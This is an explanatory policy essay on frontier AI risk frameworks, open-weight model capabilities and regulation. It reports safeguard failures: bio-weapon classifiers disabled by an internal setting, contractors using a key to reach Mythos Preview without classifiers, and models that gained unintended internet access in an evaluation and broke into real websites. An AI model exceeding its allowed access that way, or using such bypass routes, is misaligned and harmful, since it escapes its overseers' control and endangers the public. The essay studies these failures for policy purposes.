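A test helps developers set limits only while some models still fail it. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench can't show how much more it could do, and Anthropic's clearest measures of research ability no longer register improvements, according to The Next Web. When tests reach this point, companies have to rely more on expert opinion and small exercises.

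Anthropic acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached the company's threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Companies could default to caution when test results are unclear, and to some extent they do. OpenAI tightened security when it couldn't rule out Critical ability, whereas Anthropic judged a very close case to be below CB-2. Treating every unclear result as crossing the threshold would be safer, but results are now unclear so often that this could put strict limits on nearly every new model. Better tests would help both sides of the argument, but they have to be difficult enough to last for several generations of models and realistic enough that a high score is some evidence of what a model could do in an actual attack.

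### Who checks the companies?

The people who decide whether a model is safe enough also run the business that will sell it. At OpenAI, the chief executive's office also chooses the advisers on this decision. Even an honest executive may find it hard to be objective about a model that took months to build and that customers are waiting for.

Anthropic shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can report violations of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. An outside review of a Risk Report's substance is required only if the company's models have crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but had not requested one of the August report.

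Outsiders can make a difference when they get access. For its review of the February report, METR saw a draft of an internal review and passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published one review of the text it first received and another that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommends reading the first review, which lets the public see what Anthropic wrote before any outside criticism.

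For the August report, Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to look for omissions and misleading statements. The model had access to internal messages and documents, and its review took 24 minutes. It called the section it reviewed candid, but said that one part was more reassuring than the evidence justified and that Anthropic had removed an important incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic agreed the criticisms were fair. This is a quick way to find mistakes, but it isn't independent, since Anthropic trained the reviewer, which was assessing its own family of models.

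Companies have practical reasons to do most of this work themselves. They know their models best, can test them before anyone else, and can't publish everything they learn about weapons or security. They also sometimes reveal things that make them look bad. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but now thinks they are valuable, because Anthropic disclosed alarming problems it could have kept quiet about. But readers can judge only what a company has noticed and chosen to disclose.

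### The classifiers that weren't running

The most serious of those disclosures concerned Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons, the safeguard it relies on most in biology. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The contractors' employers, not Anthropic, had vetted them, and many of those firms couldn't have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers CB-1 covers.

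The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms and used the models without the classifiers.

Anthropic later had another of its models search everything users of these platforms had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest were deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few could have been dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most conversations were short and making a weapon would take long, detailed help.

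That is fairly reassuring about this incident, although someone who made their questions look like ordinary research might have escaped the search. It is less reassuring about the decisions Anthropic made in the meantime. In February, the company gave itself a "very low" rating for known weapons without considering these platforms as a possible source of risk, and it now says the rating should have been "low". Anthropic might well have reached the same cost-benefit verdict in February with the correct rating, but it reached that verdict with a wrong belief about its safeguards.

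A similar problem came to light in April. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic found out only through an outside tip, then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also didn't monitor every training run and test in which its models could use tools, because it had concentrated on the work it thought was riskiest. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during a security evaluation, and broke into real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

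Red-teaming a classifier wouldn't have caught any of these failures, because it tests only how the classifier handles requests that reach it. To find such gaps, a company has to list every route by which people or other software can reach a model, then regularly send harmless test requests through each one to confirm that the safeguards respond. Anthropic says the discovery makes it more likely that there are other similar problems it doesn't know about.

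## Do one developer's limits help if others set none?

Even if a company closed every gap in its own safeguards, someone planning an attack could use a less restricted model from another company, provided it was capable enough. The first company's limits might then inconvenience its customers without protecting anyone. How much this matters depends mainly on how soon another developer offers the same ability, because the limits still work until then.

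### Absolute and marginal risk

A developer can describe the danger of its model in two ways. Absolute risk is the risk that would exist if every developer acted as this one does. Marginal risk is what this developer adds to the risk that others already pose.

Suppose ten companies sell equally capable models with the same weak safeguards. The chance of a deadly attack in a given year is 5% with all ten models on sale and would be 1% with none. With nine it would be 4.9%, because almost anyone who lost access to one model would use another. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would lower the chance by only 0.1 percentage points. But the ten models together raise it by 4 points, which is four times the sum of those individual reductions.

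Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If the other nine companies won't change, one that withdraws takes a useful product away from its customers and prevents almost nothing. But if all ten reason like this, the chance stays at 5%.

The first company to release such a model can't use the argument, because that company is responsible for the whole increase until a second model appears. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are often in that position, since they usually sell the most capable models months before anyone gives away a similar one.

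### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the hardest to limit, because their makers can't monitor users, block requests or withdraw a model that people have downloaded. The published model keeps its refusal training, but people who download it can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by the UK's AI Security Institute.

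The institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The model did about as well as closed models four months older on short cyber tasks, and about as well as one nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models*, including one for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

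| Source | What it compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability since January | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
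| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. The British figures suggest that the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October estimate is higher than most of the summer ones, and each group uses different tests. The British institute also warned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

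*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is more informative about what an open-weight model can do than a lag in months. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 1 of 10 attempts, which no model, open or closed, had done before this year. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access, though the simulated network had no defenders watching it. In a harder test with 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, but it never produced one of the most serious kind. The best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

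Open-weight models are also cheap to run, which helps an attacker who wants to run many copies. The British institute paid about $85 for each long simulated attack by Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

### What about biology?

Most public evidence on open-weight models and biology is about which questions they will answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models on 542 questions written by specialists with doctorates. Some of the questions are too dangerous to answer for anyone, some are suitable only for vetted researchers, and some are harmless. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the questions they should have refused for the public, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio concludes that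 even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if people can freely download a capable model that answers the dangerous questions.

GLM-5.2 refused none of the biological and cyber tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A model that answers every question may answer many of them wrongly, but SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the cyber tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish that part of the test.

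Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help a well-funded weapons team. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months in biology too, an open-weight model with similar ability would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and the British institute says its cyber results don't carry over to other fields. One of the most important gaps in the evidence is that nobody has published a laboratory trial or a planning exercise with an open-weight model at that level.

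### What do developers check before publishing a model?

A developer of an open-weight model has one chance to decide whether to release it, so it needs to test what the model could do after someone has removed its safeguards. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained a version to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. Even this version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold for biology. This method tests both whether the model is dangerous in itself and whether it adds anything to what people can already download.

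Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 but was more cautious with GLM-5.3. It said it would wait two weeks before publishing the parameters because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners tested the model during that time. Z.ai then released it under a licence that lets almost anyone use it for almost anything, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks may be enough to warn the makers of a few important programs, but not to make their users safe.

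### What do companies promise if their rivals are less careful?

Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clearly no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
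- If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" here means only models that reach Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model that could replace a world-leading weapons specialist but not Anthropic's own researchers wouldn't trigger either promise to delay. Both promises also lapse in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together in capability and at least one is careless.

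Anthropic has extra rules for when it argues that the overall danger from AI is high but its own contribution is small. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how much the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is limited. In the example of the ten companies, this would at least make each of them acknowledge the 5%.

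OpenAI's 2025 framework has a more general clause, under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It says it would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The check on overall risk considers only the risk added by one company's change, so each of the ten companies could pass it.

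### Does this start a race to the bottom?

Critics fear that clauses like these will lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn, each citing the one before. If every company kept to OpenAI's version, standards could fall no lower than just above those of the least careful developer. That limit helps little if that developer gives away its model with almost no protection.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund say they reacted badly at first to Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, because they thought it made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Stopping development shows that a company takes a danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect. Anthropic's example matters because eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Williams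 and Freund worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy. Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place. The old commitment was also weaker than many people believed, since an earlier version let the company reduce its protections if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Keeping that exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They think it is better to be honest about such limits than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't keep.

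Being honest about a weak promise doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Williams and Freund suggest inexpensive promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors do, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level. They also point out that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had when they wrote.

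### Does holding back the frontier buy enough time?

Even if every dangerous ability eventually becomes freely available, a delay of a few months can be valuable. The first developer to reach an ability can give it to defenders and withhold it from everyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If other developers stay equally far behind, defenders get a similar head start with each new generation of models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling, so the buffer always ends.

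This is a good answer when attackers would otherwise use the best closed model, and when a few companies can repair the flaws. It helps much less when repairs are slow. If a hospital network has 1,000 insecure devices and can replace 50 a month, a four-month head start leaves 800 exposed and a seven-month one leaves 650. Nearly seven months after Project Glasswing began, open-source maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws they knew Claude had found.

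Some governments already seem to think the time is nearly over. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI is making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That view is too pessimistic about the best models, which were still far ahead of Kimi K3 a month later. But Uren is probably right about the abilities that were at the frontier at the start of the year.

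Governments can try to lengthen the lag. Amodei credits export controls on AI chips for much of the US lead over China and wants tighter ones. Such controls have to work before a model is public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they can reduce the risk from these models only if they target the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters.

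### Is it better to strengthen society's defences?

Supporters of resilience would put most of the effort into making attacks harder to carry out and easier to survive, whichever model the attacker uses. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on what happens afterwards. A persuasive email might be marketing or part of a fraud, and the email provider is better placed than the model to find out. They also think that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, since a failure at one of them would do more damage.

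In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing AI, because they can run open-weight models without effective limits. Rescorla recommends concentrating on the effects of the misuse instead.

In biology, the clearest opportunity is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A supplier that checks its customers and the sequences they order can stop an attacker who got all the necessary advice from an open-weight model. In the forecasts by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, screening was part of the package that removed about 90% of the added risk. Anthropic's June proposals would require screening by DNA suppliers and by companies that sell machines for making DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They also include early detection of unfamiliar pathogens, reusable masks for essential workers and cleaner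 indoor air, which would also help against natural pandemics.

To defend against cyberattacks, Anthropic recommends paying national agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as they do now, and to handle each one in less than a week. Operators of critical infrastructure would have to install updates on a fixed schedule. Anthropic also wants a reserve of the specialised equipment that electricity and water companies need, because it takes a long time to manufacture. The reserve could shorten the kind of blackout that might kill thousands of people.

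Publishing fixes faster isn't enough if users install them later. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. No developer could have refused the requests, because anyone can run GLM-5.3 without a developer's involvement.

The bigger weakness of resilience is that it takes years and money to build. Anthropic acknowledges that the most important investments can't wait for a crisis. Small hospitals and water companies have the least money for them, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI notes that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week while a hospital can't. Amodei also thinks that attackers have a strong advantage in biology, so even a generous programme might not be enough there. Resilience and limits therefore work well together,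 because limiting the best models gives defenders time to build defences, and that time is wasted if nobody builds them.

### Would a law for every developer solve the problem?

A law can make restraint look worthwhile to each company. If it binds all ten companies in the example, together they can lower the chance of an attack by up to 4 percentage points, and none loses customers to a less careful rival. Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests before anyone can sell them. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish information.

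| Law or proposal | Status | What developers must do | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect models from theft | Yes, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw one |
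| Anthropic's June framework | Proposal | Also have an independent evaluator assess the risks | Yes, with several options for how |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Leaked draft, under revision | Use outside evaluators, who would need no licence | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

SB 53 makes a company keep the promises in its framework, but the company writes those promises and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The Illinois law is also about transparency. The White House has a voluntary scheme that reviews some closed models for cyber risks. According to The Next Web, the scheme has so far left out open-weight models.

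On 16 October, Politico published a confidential version of Anthropic's draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. They also objected that it would override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal. Anthropic said the draft's wording about state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

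The requirement to go to court is easier to defend, because it makes it harder for a president to punish a disliked company by declaring its models unsafe. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that this is a realistic worry. However, a government that has to prove an imminent catastrophe will usually be too late to contain an open-weight model, because people will have copied it by the time the judge decides.

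American laws also don't cover some of the most important developers. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Anthropic's proposal has the same revenue threshold but would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The EU has no revenue test for its rules on the most capable models, and it exempts open-weight models from some duties only if they don't pose large-scale risks. However, the EU can't retrieve model weights that people have already downloaded.

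A law would therefore need a counterpart in China, where the leading open-weight models come from. China regulates AI, but its rules are mostly about political content and social stability, according to Graham Webster of Stanford University, quoted in The Next Web. There may be some common ground, since the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which Chinese researchers led with a colleague from Cambridge, calls for coordinated governance of open-weight models and shared reporting of incidents. That call is still far from a treaty that would stop a company from publishing a dangerous model, and the report found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for either coordinated governance or incident reporting.

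### The case for stopping

Some people conclude that nobody should build more capable models for now. Their argument is strong if open-weight models keep catching up with closed ones within a few months. Limits on a closed model then help only for those months, while important defences take years to build. Each advance at the frontier therefore makes a new ability available to everyone before society is ready, and nobody can take it back. A halt would give defenders the years they need. It would also slow the developers behind the frontier, at least to the extent that they learn from the leaders' models.

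On 12 November 2026, several nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it harder for the companies to deny the danger. But to win, the nonprofits would have to convince a court that selling a product with uncertain, worldwide risks is an unfair business practice, which would be a very broad reading of a law about fair dealing.

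Even if the suit succeeded, it would bind only five American companies. If developers elsewhere continued, they would eventually take the lead, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and publish the results. Anthropic gives this argument for not pausing alone, and it is convenient for a company that wants to continue. The argument is a good reason to prefer a halt that covers every country, and it doesn't show that such a halt would be bad.

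Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), mainly because they expect AI systems to pursue goals of their own. They want governments to monitor large collections of AI chips. This would be easier than policing misuse in one respect, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres that are hard to hide, while an attacker can run an existing model in private. However, governments would have to agree to give up a technology they consider vital to their economies and armies. They would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved.

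Even if every country obeyed a halt, it would delay medicines and better security tools that depend on more capable models, and today's open-weight models would stay in circulation. Rescorla expects people to keep finding new uses for existing models even if progress stopped today, and some of those uses would be malicious. The case for a halt is therefore weakest for someone who mainly fears ordinary cybercrime, which current models already make easier. It is much stronger for someone who thinks the next few generations of models could let a small team create a pandemic, because no open-weight model is yet known to make that possible.
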